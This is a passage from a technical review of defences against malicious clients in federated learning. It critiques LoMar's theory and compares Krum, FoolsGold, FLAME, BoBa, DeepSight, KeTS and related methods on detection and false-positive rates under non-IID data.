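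Edin and colleagues also found that ResNet18 updates had strong structure within each client, with the columns of a layer's update matrix resembling each other. This reduces the dimension, but it can still be large. One layer they studied has 2,359,296 weights, which form a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix. Rank-10 matrices of this size still have 30,620 degrees of freedom, because each client can have its own ten directions. *FedLore* (2026) describes a training method in which directions differ between clients, because each client builds a low-dimensional subspace from its own gradient, and uses this to explain why local projection fails in federated learning.

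### What reducing the dimension costs

If updates have many dimensions, the server can reduce them, most simply by projecting every update onto the same random directions. With 50 directions, the spread of squared distances in the Gaussian example rises from 1.6% to 20%, so a kernel can again tell near neighbours from far ones. But the half-deviation attack on two digits still adds only about 2.5% to the squared distance. That was larger than the random spread before the projection and is about an eighth of it afterwards, so the attack is harder to find even though the density is easier to estimate.

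In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) keep a random sample of each update's entries, which they say is to avoid the curse of dimensionality. They acknowledge that random sampling may not give the best representation. If an attack shows in only 64 entries, as in Auror's experiment with 7s and 8s, a 1% sample misses all of them about half the time. Their detector then learns to compress the sample further, using updates from a model trained centrally on a public dataset. A learned compression can keep the directions that matter, but the server needs suitable public data.

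*FedSLoP* (2026) makes updates low-dimensional by confining every client's training to a random subspace, which the server picks anew each round. If the server accepts only coordinates in that subspace, it can't detect any part of an attack that lies outside, but that part can't affect the model either. A server that projects updates only to detect attacks, then averages the full updates, doesn't have this protection. Because the subspace changes, the server also can't directly compare coordinates between rounds.

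Good training performance in a subspace is not evidence that the subspace separates clients. *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that low-rank projection preserves performance in centralised training, but that existing subspace methods generally prioritise efficiency over robustness to differences between clients. Compression keeps the directions with the most energy, and an attack on a few parameters may have too little energy to be kept.

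Selecting the final layer is a more targeted way to detect flipped labels. In the version of ResNet18 that Edin and colleagues used, it reduces the number of parameters from 11,181,642 to 5,130. That removes most of the irrelevant variation, but 5,130 dimensions are still far too many for density estimation. The server also can't see changes in earlier layers, where an attacker who knew about the selection could hide malicious changes. For softmax regression, the final layer is the whole model, so selecting it doesn't reduce the number of parameters.

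Cosine distance ignores the length of an update. This keeps a client from looking suspicious merely because it took larger steps, but it also hides attacks that multiply an update by ten. Ignoring length removes only one dimension, so it barely reduces the problem of high dimensionality. Cosine similarities between independent Gaussian updates with 7,850 entries are within a few hundredths of zero, so these similarities concentrate just as Euclidean distances do.

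Cosine similarity also depends on the current model. Edin and colleagues show that in linear regression two clients with overlapping data can have a similarity of zero at some parameter values and not at others. For example, suppose the clients' gradients are $w - c_1$ and $w - c_2$, where $c_1 = (-1, 0)$ and $c_2 = (1, 0)$ are the parameters that best fit each client's data. With the data unchanged, the similarity is 0.98 at $w = (0, 10)$, 0 at $(0, 1)$, and −1 at $(0, 0)$.

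### LoMar's theorem on honest scores

Both of LoMar's theorems closely follow theorems by Tang and He about outliers in general. The proof that a clean update's score tends to 1 as the number of clients grows assumes that updates come from a continuous distribution and that an update's neighbours are spread uniformly around it.

Tang and He keep the number of neighbours $k$ fixed while the number of points grows, which suggests a reason for the result. The $k$ nearest neighbours get closer to the update until the distances between all these points are much smaller than the kernel width. Each kernel then has nearly the same height at all of them, so the density ratio approaches 1.

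The scores of malicious updates also tend to 1 if those updates come from a continuous distribution and their number grows. The theorem therefore does little to justify 1 as the boundary between clean and malicious updates.

Getting close to the limit also takes a very large number of clients. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbours takes about $2^d$ times as many clients, or $10^{236}$ times as many for one digit's parameters.

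### LoMar's bound on false alarms

LoMar's main text and appendix give different bounds on the false-alarm rate at a threshold $\epsilon_m$. Both contain the factor

$$A = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{(k+1)(\epsilon_m-1)}{V\,(2k+1+\epsilon_m)}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the volume of the neighbourhood. If $\bar h$ is the average bandwidth, the bound in the main text is $e^{-4\pi \bar h A}$, while the appendix derives

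$$e^{-2A\,(2\pi \bar h^2)^r}$$

With $r = 1$, the appendix version matches the one in the main text, except that it has $\bar h^2$ where the main text has $\bar h$. At a bandwidth of 0.01, this makes the main text's exponent 100 times larger than the derivation supports.

The meaning of $r$ is a bigger problem. Tang and He's bound uses $d$, the number of dimensions, in its place, but elsewhere in LoMar $r$ is the index of a label. The bound in the main text is therefore the one for one-dimensional data, whereas each digit has 785 parameters.

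The bound is useless at the real dimension, 785. The proof assumes that the neighbours fill a ball uniformly and that the density estimates inside it average $1/V$. In 785 dimensions, a bell-curve bump of width 1 has nearly all its mass at a distance of about 28 from its centre, so the ball needs a radius of at least about 28 for this average to be plausible. At that radius, the size of the exponent is below $10^{-330}$ for any threshold, so the bound on the false-alarm rate equals 1 to more than 300 decimal places.

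The bound is weak even in one dimension. With a kernel width of 1, a threshold of 2 and ten neighbours within one kernel width, it allows false alarms on up to 93% of clean updates. With 100 neighbours, it allows up to 99%. The bound doesn't improve with more neighbours, as it should, because the proof assumes each neighbour can change the result by an amount that does not shrink as $k$ grows.

The theorem's upper bound is weak, so LoMar may have fewer false alarms than the bound allows. The proof also assumes that the neighbours are independent, an assumption that colluding attackers violate.

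Neither theorem uses the assumption that updates resemble inputs, so dropping it leaves both exactly as strong, or as weak, as they were.

### What is left of the method

LoMar's score doesn't need the assumption either, and a simpler description fits what it computes. Let $\bar d_i$ be the average squared distance from update $i$ to its neighbours, and let $\bar D_i$ be the corresponding average for the neighbours themselves. With a wide Gaussian kernel, the score is approximately

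$$F(i) \approx \exp\left(\frac{\bar d_i - \bar D_i}{2h^2}\right)$$

An update scores high when its average distance to its neighbours is greater than their average distance to their own neighbours. Li and colleagues similarly describe the score as statistically equivalent to a ratio of these two averages. With a very narrow kernel, the score depends almost entirely on distances to nearest neighbours. The server can calculate either version without estimating a density.

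With a wide kernel, the product over labels is also harmless, even though the rows for different classes depend on each other. Multiplying the exponentials for the ten digits adds their squared distances, which gives the squared distance for the whole update.

Three claims in LoMar's justification do not hold: that $F(i)$ is a ratio of probabilities, that a threshold of 1 is statistically derived, and that an isolated update implies unusual data. Without them, LoMar is a distance-based outlier detector that depends on the separability claim. It can work when an attack moves updates by more than honest clients' updates differ from each other, whatever the inputs look like. Tang and He avoid a threshold by ranking points by score and reporting the top $n$, but a server that did the same would have to guess how many of its clients were malicious.

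## What happens to detection accuracy when honest clients differ

A distance-based detector such as LoMar can wrongly flag an honest client with rare data if updates reflect the data well, because that client's update will also be rare. If updates reflect the data poorly, the detector can miss an attacker whose poisoned dataset produces an ordinary update.

Suppose a detector gives each client a score and flags every score above a threshold. Honest scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and malicious scores follow one with the same spread centred on a higher value. The distance between the two centres is the shift that poisoning causes.

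| Standard deviation | Shift from poisoning | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

In the second row, the clients' data vary more, and both error rates rise. Raising the threshold to 4 brings the false positive rate back down, but the detector then misses half of the attackers. In the last row, the honest clients are as alike as in the first, but poisoning barely changes the updates. The detector misses most attackers without flagging any more honest clients, much as Auror did when attackers diluted their poisoned data.

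Model poisoners can also send updates further from the honest average when honest updates vary more. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Min-Max attack, in which the attacker sends a harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Suppose there are 50 honest updates of length 1, and the attacker wants to push against their average. If every pair of honest updates is 0.2 apart, the attacker can at most send the average shortened by about 14%. If the honest updates are all at right angles to each other, the attacker can reverse the average and make it six times as long, so nine such attackers would outweigh all 50 honest clients.

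An attacker can copy an honest update exactly, which Zhang and colleagues call the Mimic attack. No detector can tell the copy from the original by comparing them. With IID data the attack does little harm, but with non-IID data it gives one client's unusual data extra weight.

### What false positives do to precision

The table uses LoMar's MNIST setting of 1,000 honest and 100 malicious clients. It shows what happens if a detector catches 95 of the attackers and its false positive rate rises from 5% to 20%.

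| False positive rate | Honest clients flagged | Precision | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 66% | 95% |
| 20% | 200 | 32% | 81% |

At the higher rate, two out of three flagged clients are honest. Detection accuracy is a poor measure when attackers are rare. A detector that flagged nobody would be 91% accurate, because it would be right about all 1,000 honest clients.

The detector with 200 false positives could still protect the model. It leaves 800 honest clients and five attackers, which reduces the malicious share from 9.1% to 0.6%. If the data is IID, the remaining 800 clients can easily make up for the 200 that the server rejected, but if it is non-IID, the harm depends on which clients the server rejected.

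### Model accuracy and detection accuracy

Many studies of skewed data, including LoMar, report the accuracy of the final model, which is only indirect evidence about detection. In LoMar, Li and colleagues gave each client a share λ of examples from one major label and drew the rest at random from the whole dataset. An MNIST client with 600 images has about 19% in the major label at λ = 0.1 and about 91% at λ = 0.9.

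Over this range, the accuracy of the model trained with Krum fell from 61.2% to 15.5% on MNIST. LoMar's accuracy fell by less, though Li and colleagues plot the decline without giving figures in the text. On the face dataset, no defence lost much accuracy until λ reached 0.7. After that, the older defences lost accuracy sharply and LoMar lost less. In the model-poisoning test, LoMar was ahead of FoolsGold with Krum by about 30% at λ = 0.9.

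Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the defences mistaking skewed honest updates for malicious ones. This is plausible, but they plotted ROC curves only for λ = 0, so they did not measure how detection changed with skew. Skewed data also slow training when there is no defence.

False positives probably can't explain all of Krum's drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues describe a version of Krum that removes as many clients as there are attackers, which is 100 here. Even if all 100 removed clients were honest, the false positive rate would be only 10%. If each digit is the major label of 100 clients, the worst case would remove the main holders of one digit, and the other 900 clients would still have about six images of it each. That should not reduce accuracy to 15.5%. The result fits the original Krum, which keeps a single update per round, better than the version in the paper. A model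 trained by one client with 91% of its images in one digit would mostly predict that digit.

In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues ran defences with no attackers to measure how much accuracy is lost to the defences themselves. Twenty clients trained on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 with increasing label skew. On Fashion-MNIST, Krum lost more accuracy than the median or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Krum's accuracy loss also tended to grow with the skew. On CIFAR-10, it apparently reached about 30 percentage points.

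Li, Ngai and Voigt also found that some aggregation rules failed on non-IID data without any attackers. A small example shows how the median can fail this way. Suppose the clients fall into ten equal groups, each holding images of a different digit, and a certain pixel is on in 80% of the images of 7s and 20% of the images of every other digit. Each client takes one gradient step on a softmax regression model from zero weights, with learning rate $\eta$.

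| Weight from this pixel to | Average update | Median update |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.054η | −0.02η |
| Any other digit | −0.006η | −0.02η |

Averaging teaches the model that the pixel suggests a 7. For each digit, only the 10% of clients who hold that digit raise its weight, and the median filters out their updates. The median therefore changes all ten weights equally, which has no effect on softmax probabilities, so the model learns nothing from this pixel.

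A failing defence can also appear to improve when it is judged by model accuracy. When Tian and colleagues added attackers on CIFAR-10, Krum lost less accuracy to the attack as the data became more skewed. They warn against reading this as better robustness, because the attack-free accuracy used for comparison had also dropped sharply.

### Why Krum and FoolsGold draw opposite conclusions

Krum and FoolsGold both assume that updates carry some information about the clients' data. The original Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $K-M-2$ nearest neighbours, where $M$ of the $K$ clients are malicious, and keeps the update with the lowest total. This makes sense if honest clients have similar data. FoolsGold reduces the weight of updates that point in nearly the same direction, which makes sense if honest clients have different data and the attackers share a goal.

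Suppose five honest clients and two attackers each send an update of length 1. The attackers' updates are identical and at right angles to the honest ones. Each client's Krum total then covers three neighbours.

| Honest updates | Krum total, honest | Krum total, malicious | Krum keeps | Updates with an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 4 | An honest update | All seven |
| All at right angles | 6 | 4 | A malicious update | The two malicious ones |

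Krum succeeds in the first case and fails in the second. FoolsGold can single out the attackers only in the second case. If the first case had only one attacker, that client would be the only one whose update resembled no other, and FoolsGold would penalise the honest clients instead. Tian and colleagues also criticise FoolsGold for adapting poorly to a single attacker or to honest clients with similar data.

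According to Li, Ngai and Voigt, the proof that Krum converges requires the expected update to be large compared with the variation between updates. Non-IID data increase that variation, so the guarantee is less likely to hold as clients differ more.

*FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) compared these defences on backdoor attacks, which make a model misclassify only inputs that contain a chosen trigger. A quarter of the clients were malicious. These clients trained their models to stay close to honest ones and then scaled up the updates. The table shows accuracy on the main task, then the success rate of the backdoor.

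| Method | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.6%, – | 86.6%, – | 96.7%, – |
| Krum | 21.3%, 100% | 23.9%, 100% | 91.0%, 100% |
| FoolsGold | 22.5%, 0% | 77.6%, 0% | 95.7%, 0% |
| FLAME | 22.5%, 0% | 85.6%, 0% | 96.1%, 0% |
| Auror | 10.5%, 100% | 30.1%, 0% | 71.9%, 100% |

FoolsGold blocked every backdoor. It barely reduced the model's accuracy on Reddit, a next-word prediction task with naturally non-IID data, but reduced it by nine points on CIFAR-10, where clients were more alike. This fits its assumption that honest clients differ from one another. Krum accepted the backdoor in every test, probably because the attackers had trained their models to resemble honest ones.

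LoMar's comparison also suggests that FoolsGold reduces accuracy when clients' data are IID. FoolsGold protected the attacked MNIST digit, but accuracy on the digits not involved in the attack was only 51.2%, compared with 94.6% for the unattacked model. The loss on the other two datasets was about three percentage points. The MNIST figure may be unreliable because the reported accuracies for FoolsGold on MNIST are inconsistent.

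Krum can work well when its assumption holds. In an IID test by Tian and colleagues, four of the 20 clients were label-flipping attackers. With plain averaging, the model misclassified 18.7% of the targeted images as the attackers wanted. Krum reduced this to 7.6%, about the same as would be expected without an attack. With eight attackers and small batches, however, Krum did worse than averaging. Tian and colleagues suggest that the single update Krum kept was sometimes poisoned.

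### FLAME and other clustering defences

FLAME groups client models with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters from dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance, and labels isolated points as outliers. FLAME rejects these outliers and also uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one client contributes and adds random noise.

Fereidooni and colleagues argue that FLAME's outlier filter is practical mainly for IID data, and *FL-CLEANER* criticises earlier detectors in general on similar grounds. The best available detection rates come from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival defence and so is not an independent benchmark. Its CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, and each image had a 50% chance of going to the group of clients assigned to its label.

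The false positive and false negative columns in the published table appear to be swapped. One row lists a false positive rate of 100%, a false negative rate of 0% and an accuracy of 70%. Those error rates would mean that the detector flagged every client, but with 30% malicious clients, that would give an accuracy of 30%. An accuracy of 70% is what a detector would get by flagging no one. The FLAME figures also match their reported accuracies only after a swap. The table below corrects the columns and adds the average number of clients FLAME kept per round.

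| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate | Clients kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% | 57 |
| Trim (updates crafted to distort the aggregate) | 91% | 28% | 53 |
| Scaling (enlarged backdoor updates) | 93% | 20% | 58 |
| Distributed backdoor | 93% | 23% | 56 |
| Trim and distributed backdoor | 96% | 25% | 54 |
| Scaling and distributed backdoor | 100% | 16% | 59 |
| Adaptive | 66% | 18% | 68 |

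FLAME caught most attackers in every attack except the adaptive one, but it also rejected many honest clients. Its rates under the scaling attack are close to those in the second row of the precision example, so with one attacker for every ten honest clients, about two thirds of the clients it flags would be honest.

The last column suggests a reason. FLAME kept between 53 and 59 clients in every case but one, whether 30 of the clients were malicious or none were. It behaved as if the main cluster always covered slightly more than half of the clients, so when there were no attackers, every client it rejected was honest.

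Label skew may therefore not be the main cause of these false positives. Dou and colleagues also varied the skew from 0.1, which is IID for ten classes, to 0.9, and FLAME's detection accuracy stayed between 71% and 77%. This is evidence against the view that clustering works on IID data and fails on non-IID data, but it is not decisive, because different mixtures of false positives and missed attackers can produce the same accuracy.

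Detection accuracy also depends on what the defense clusters. FreqFed uses HDBSCAN too, but first converts each model's parameters into frequency components and keeps only the low-frequency ones. With no attack, it flagged 11% to 19% of honest clients across five datasets, compared with 35% to 44% for FLAME. DeepSight, designed with non-IID data in mind, flagged none on CIFAR-10. Under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, FreqFed's detection rate was 73%, only slightly higher than FLAME's.

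Low false positive rates are also easier to achieve against some attacks than others, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. They complain that researchers often evaluate defences in isolation, against few attacks and with inconsistent settings.

### The evaluation with up to 5,000 devices

*Large-Scale Federated Learning for IoT Devices* (Atmoko, Setiawan and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. In its simulations of between 100 and 5,000 devices with non-IID data, the share of malicious updates that each defence correctly identified was 30.6% for the median, 23.2% for Krum and 19.7% for the trimmed mean.

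None of these methods is a clustering or density-based detector, and it is unclear what counts as identifying an update with them. The median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, so they never accept or reject a whole client. Krum, as the paper defines it, keeps one update and discards the rest, so counting discarded updates as flagged would give a detection rate near 100%.

The trimmed mean's result may be no better than chance. Atmoko and colleagues set it to remove the highest 10% and lowest 10% of values, so removing the same share at random would eliminate 20% of the malicious ones. They report a rate of 19.7%. They don't give false positive rates, which could show whether the method did better than chance.

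The experiments also can't show that skewed data or large scale caused the low rates. Every experiment used the same level of skew, with no IID comparison, and the paper does not break detection down by the number of devices. Model accuracy fell from 91.8% with 100 devices to 77.2% with 5,000, but much of that decline may be due to each device having so little data. The datasets stayed the same size, so each device would have 600 MNIST images with 100 devices but only about 12 with 5,000.

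Some of the attack results are inconsistent too. The average success rate against plain averaging is 87.9% in one table, but the four attack types in another table average 78.2%. Each of the other three defences has exactly the same success rate for all four attack types, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The 31% figure is therefore weak evidence about detection in general and almost no evidence about LoMar or FLAME.

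### Which honest clients the server rejects

Errors are more harmful when they fall repeatedly on the same kind of client. *FedPCA* (2025) points out that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have a high loss. A high loss usually means a large gradient, so a detector that flags large updates can easily confuse the two kinds of client.

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which honest clients different defences rejected. Each round had ten honest clients and four attackers, and the server could reject up to four updates. The table covers H-nobs, which rejects the longest updates, and BOBA, which checks whether an update looks like a mixture of the updates that different classes produce. For each method, the first figure is the share of malicious updates rejected, and the second is the share rejected among the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss.

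| Dataset | H-nobs | BOBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63%, 35% | 27%, 0.3% |
| MNIST | 61%, 36% | 37%, 6% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 66%, 24% | 14%, 0% |
| AG News (news articles) | 69%, 22% | 30%, 0% |

BOBA spared the high-loss clients but missed most of the attackers. H-nobs caught more attackers, but it also rejected many more high-loss clients. Assuming H-nobs always used all four rejections, it was two to four times as likely to reject an honest client in the highest-loss fifth as any other honest client. Under the worst attack on MNIST, it rejected 92% of the high-loss group.

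These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary FedAvg. The clients in this system multiply their updates by their loss, to give more influence to clients on which the model performs poorly. High-loss clients therefore send longer updates, and H-nobs screens for long updates.

Rejecting honest clients does the most damage when they are the only ones with examples of a class. Suppose ten of the 1,000 honest clients hold every example of a class that makes up 1% of the test data. A detector catches 95 of the 100 attackers and flags only these ten honest clients. Its false positive rate is 1%, its precision is 90% and its accuracy is 98.6%. The model never learns the class, but its overall test accuracy falls by no more than about one percentage point.

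Training can then make the problem worse. When the features entering the final layer are non-negative, a gradient step on examples of other classes can only lower the missing class's weights or leave them unchanged, so each round without the ten clients tends to make the model less likely to predict their class. If the probability it gives that class on their examples falls from 10% to 1%, their loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Meanwhile, the other clients' updates shrink as the model fits their data, so the ten clients look even more unusual.

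Wrongly flagged clients may also be harmed outside the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to their reputation, exclusion from future tasks and lost payments for taking part. It suggests that designers ask whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an attacker. Excluding the ten clients in the example could well do more harm, since it has the same effect on their class as a successful poisoning attack.

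## Whether defences without the assumption detect better

Most newer defences do not rely on the literal claim that updates follow the distribution of the training data, and their designers report good results on non-IID data. Many papers give the final model's accuracy and the attack success rate (the share of targeted inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants) instead of detection rates. Almost all the figures below come from each method's own designers.

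### Comparing clients that have similar labels

An honest client with rare data looks less unusual beside other clients with the same kind of data. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, build a backdoor defence on this idea. (BoBa is not the same method as BOBA, which *FUSE* tested.) It relies on the informative claim to group clients and on the separability claim only within each group:

1. The server estimates from the final layer which classes each client has in quantity.
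2. It forms one group per class. A client can join several groups, but all clients join about the same number, so an attacker gains little by pretending to have every class.
3. Within each group, every client's update counts as a vote for the update with the highest cosine similarity to it.
4. The server weights each client in proportion to $e^K$, where $K$ is the client's total number of votes.

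The tests used 50 clients, ten per round, and on average a quarter of the participants were malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, six backdoor attacks succeeded between 11% and 83% of the time with plain averaging, between 2% and 47% with FreqFed, and at most 0.3% with BoBa. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of plain averaging. Attack success also stayed low when Jiang and colleagues varied the skew. However, clients in their main non-IID split still held five to seven of the ten classes, a much milder skew than the two digits per client in McMahan and colleagues' split.

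Jiang and colleagues plot trust scores only for malicious clients, so these results do not show how many honest clients get little weight under BoBa. A client with eight votes gets 55 times the weight of a client with four, so a few clients with many votes could supply most of the new model.

Under the voting rule, two colluding attackers who send identical updates vote for each other in every group they share, which gives each of them about the average number of votes. BoBa nevertheless held an attack of this kind to 0.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Perhaps the exponential gives any client with an average number of votes, honest or not, very little influence.

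### Looking for unusually narrow data

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, assume that a backdoor attacker's dataset has less varied labels than an honest one. They argue that a small share of poisoned examples produces a weak backdoor, which honest clients' updates outweigh once the server shortens long updates, and that a large share concentrates the training data on the attacker's chosen label, which is detectable in the final layer.

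For each class, DeepSight adds up the absolute changes in the final layer's weights and bias, squares the total and divides it by the sum of the squares for all classes. It then counts the classes whose value exceeds a fraction of the largest one. The fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is greater. DeepSight treats a client as suspicious if its count is below half the median. Multiplying the whole update by ten does not change the count, so an attacker cannot avoid detection by scaling the update.

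Suppose there are ten classes and most clients change all ten rows equally, so each has a count of ten. Another client changes one row by 10 and the other nine by 3. The squares of these changes are 100 and 9. The cut-off is a tenth of the largest square, which is 10, so only one row counts and DeepSight marks the client as suspicious. An honest client with images of only one class could easily send the same update.

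DeepSight combines this count with clustering. It groups clients by their final-layer changes, by the cosine similarity of their final-layer biases, and by how their models' predictions on 20,000 random inputs differ from the shared model's. It rejects a cluster only if enough of its members are suspicious. This protects an honest client clustered with clients who have varied data, but not a small group of honest clients who all hold the same single class. The count is also not well suited to detecting label flipping, since an attacker who relabels 7s as 1s still has nine of the ten labels.

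In a network-intrusion example from Rieger and colleagues, 70 honest models had clearly higher counts than 30 poisoned ones. In an attack-free test by Fereidooni and colleagues, DeepSight flagged no honest clients on CIFAR-10. This result is also encouraging, but it is not fully independent because Rieger co-wrote that paper.

### Comparing what the models output

A server can also run the clients' models on chosen inputs and ignore their parameters. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* does this with 100 clean test examples per class. For each client's model, the server computes the cosine distance between the outputs for every pair of examples, which gives a matrix showing which examples the model gives similar outputs for. The less two clients' matrices correlate, the greater the distance the server assigns between the clients.

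The method scores each client with the local outlier factor (LOF), setting $k$ to half the number of clients. Its main theorem concerns reachability distances, the smoothed distances that LOF uses. If the largest such distance within a dense honest group is $1+\epsilon$ times the smallest, every honest client in the group satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+\epsilon} \le \mathrm{LOF} \le 1+\epsilon$$

If distances range from 0.10 to 0.12, honest scores lie between 0.83 and 1.2, below the paper's usual threshold of 1.5. If they range from 0.10 to 0.30, the theorem allows scores up to 3 and no longer rules out false positives. The theorem therefore rules out false positives only when honest clients are roughly evenly spaced, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of their data.

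A second theorem guarantees that any client's score is at least its smallest reachability distance divided by the largest one among its neighbours. If an attacker's smallest distance is 0.30 and its neighbours' largest is 0.12, the attacker scores at least 2.5. The guarantee is weaker when the neighbours include other attackers, because their distances are large too.

#### Why one threshold fails

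Attackers can partly hide each other. Suppose seven honest clients are at the whole numbers from 0 to 6 and two attackers are at 9 and 10, with $k = 4$ and a threshold of 1.5. The attacker at 10 scores 1.66, but the one at 9 scores only 1.47 and goes undetected. If the server removes the attacker at 10 and recalculates, the one at 9 scores 1.67. The method therefore repeats the calculation until it finds no more outliers.

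Repetition does not always help. If the attackers are at 8 and 12 instead, removing the one at 12 lowers the other attacker's score from 1.41 to 1.35. The paper proves only that the lower bound on a remaining attacker's score does not fall.

The other difficulty is that skewed data and larger numbers of attackers change every client's score, so the method adjusts the threshold. The new threshold is the average LOF of the remaining clients whose average distance to the others is above the mean. Since some clients are always above the mean, the method adjusts the threshold only if their distances exceed a preset limit. The researchers take that limit from honest clients in early rounds, when they expect no attack.

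#### What it detected

The tests used three image and two text datasets and ten clients, with up to four attackers. The models included ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and an LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence) for Yahoo questions. The table averages results across the five datasets and includes Spectral, an older detector that flags updates it reconstructs badly.

| Method and data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
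|---|---|---|
| Output comparison, IID | 100% | 1.4% |
| Output comparison, non-IID | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| Spectral, IID | 85% | 23% |
| Spectral, non-IID | 85% | 25% |

These are the best published detection rates among the newer methods discussed here, and non-IID data barely affected them. In a separate test with non-IID MNIST data, the method caught every client that relabelled 1s as 7s and wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest clients.

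Each dataset had 15 test settings, with a total of only 120 honest and 30 malicious clients, so one missed attacker changes the detection rate by about three points. On the image datasets, attackers also trained for ten epochs while honest clients trained for five, so the detector may have partly picked up the extra training. The extra training cannot explain the text results, where everyone trained for one epoch and the method made no errors on non-IID data.

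The method also seems to exclude useful clients sometimes. In one non-IID Fashion-MNIST test, its model was 81.7% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 86.7% for plain averaging.

Other defences compare features inside the network instead of final outputs. *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) describes two that use features from the second-to-last layer. FLARE needs an extra dataset, while FedCC does not but may become unstable on non-IID data. PenTiDef compresses these features before clustering the clients. Phan and colleagues report that it detected attacks on network traffic data better than both, with up to 8 of 20 clients malicious.

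### Comparing a client with its own past

An honest client with rare data will probably have similar data next round. *KeTS* therefore compares each client's update with that client's previous one. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If $S$ is the cosine similarity between the two updates and $D$ is the Euclidean distance between them, the score falls each round by

$$0.1\,\big[(1-S) + D\big]$$

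A negative $S$ immediately reduces a client's trust score to zero and permanently removes the client. The server then fits a kernel density estimate to the trust scores and keeps the clients whose scores are above its last dip. Density estimation is much more reasonable here than in LoMar because each client contributes a single number.

However, a client can never regain trust under KeTS. With $S = 0.9$ and $D = 0.5$, a client loses 0.06 per round and reaches zero in 17 rounds. An honest client's updates can also reverse direction late in training. In a one-parameter model, if a value of 2 fits a client's data best and the shared model moves from 1.9 to 2.1, the client's update changes from positive to negative, and KeTS would expel the client.

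The published tests may not have reached that stage. Without an attack, the MNIST model was only 84% accurate, so it probably still had a lot of room to improve and honest clients' updates still pointed in the same direction.

In these tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious and used six attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. With KeTS, average accuracy on non-IID data stayed above 82% on MNIST, 97% on KDDCup99, and 60% on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without attacks, its accuracy was within about one percentage point of plain averaging on every dataset. The paper does not give detection or false positive rates.

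The method is weakest against attackers who behave consistently. Its designers acknowledge that label flipping appears benign under KeTS, because a client that uses the same false labels each round sends a natural sequence of updates. Sign-flipping attackers, who train honestly and then reverse their updates, are also consistent, and they reduced the Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy to 30%.

An extended version raised this to 73% by also rejecting clients whose updates disagree with the previous global update, but this check again requires honest clients to resemble one another. The test used milder label skew than the main Fashion-MNIST experiments, so it does not show whether the extension would wrongly reject clients with rare data.

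#### Adding a comparison between clients

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) compares each client's update with the client's own history and with other clients' updates. The server clusters the final-layer updates and treats the cluster whose members are most alike as malicious, which is close to FoolsGold's assumption. It also measures how similar each client's update is to a running average of that client's past updates, groups the clients by this similarity, and treats the smaller group as suspect. Where the remaining clients' updates would move a parameter in different directions, the server reverses the average change to that parameter.

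It is unclear whether the server removes only clients that fail both checks, as described in the text, or any client that fails either one, as in the printed algorithm. The second rule would flag more honest clients.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and then attack success, with 30% of 20 clients malicious. A lower α means more label skew.

| Client data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
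| IID | 90.0%, 3.6% | 72.6%, 4.1% |
| Non-IID, α = 1.0 | 88.2%, 9.1% | 56.3%, 10.6% |
| Non-IID, α = 0.5 | 79.2%, 20.1% | 42.7%, 13.0% |

STAR-FL did clearly worse as the clients' data grew more different. Tabassum and Wu do not give accuracy without a defence for these non-IID splits, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy came from rejecting honest clients. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.7, STAR-FL reduced attack success from 52% to 7% but also lowered accuracy by about six points.

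Tabassum and Wu also tested the components separately, on IID data with 10% malicious clients. The figures are attack success rates.

| Components used | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between clients | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Comparison with the client's past | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Both comparisons | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Reversal of disputed changes only | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| All three | 2.3% | 3.2% |

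Reversing disputed changes worked about as well as the detectors, even though it does not identify any attackers. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence detects malicious clients.

The main experiments also favoured comparing clients with their past behaviour, because attackers poisoned their data only every third round and so behaved inconsistently. STAR-FL still kept attack success to 4.3% or less on IID data when attackers poisoned every round, but its other components may explain this.

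### Learning what honest updates look like

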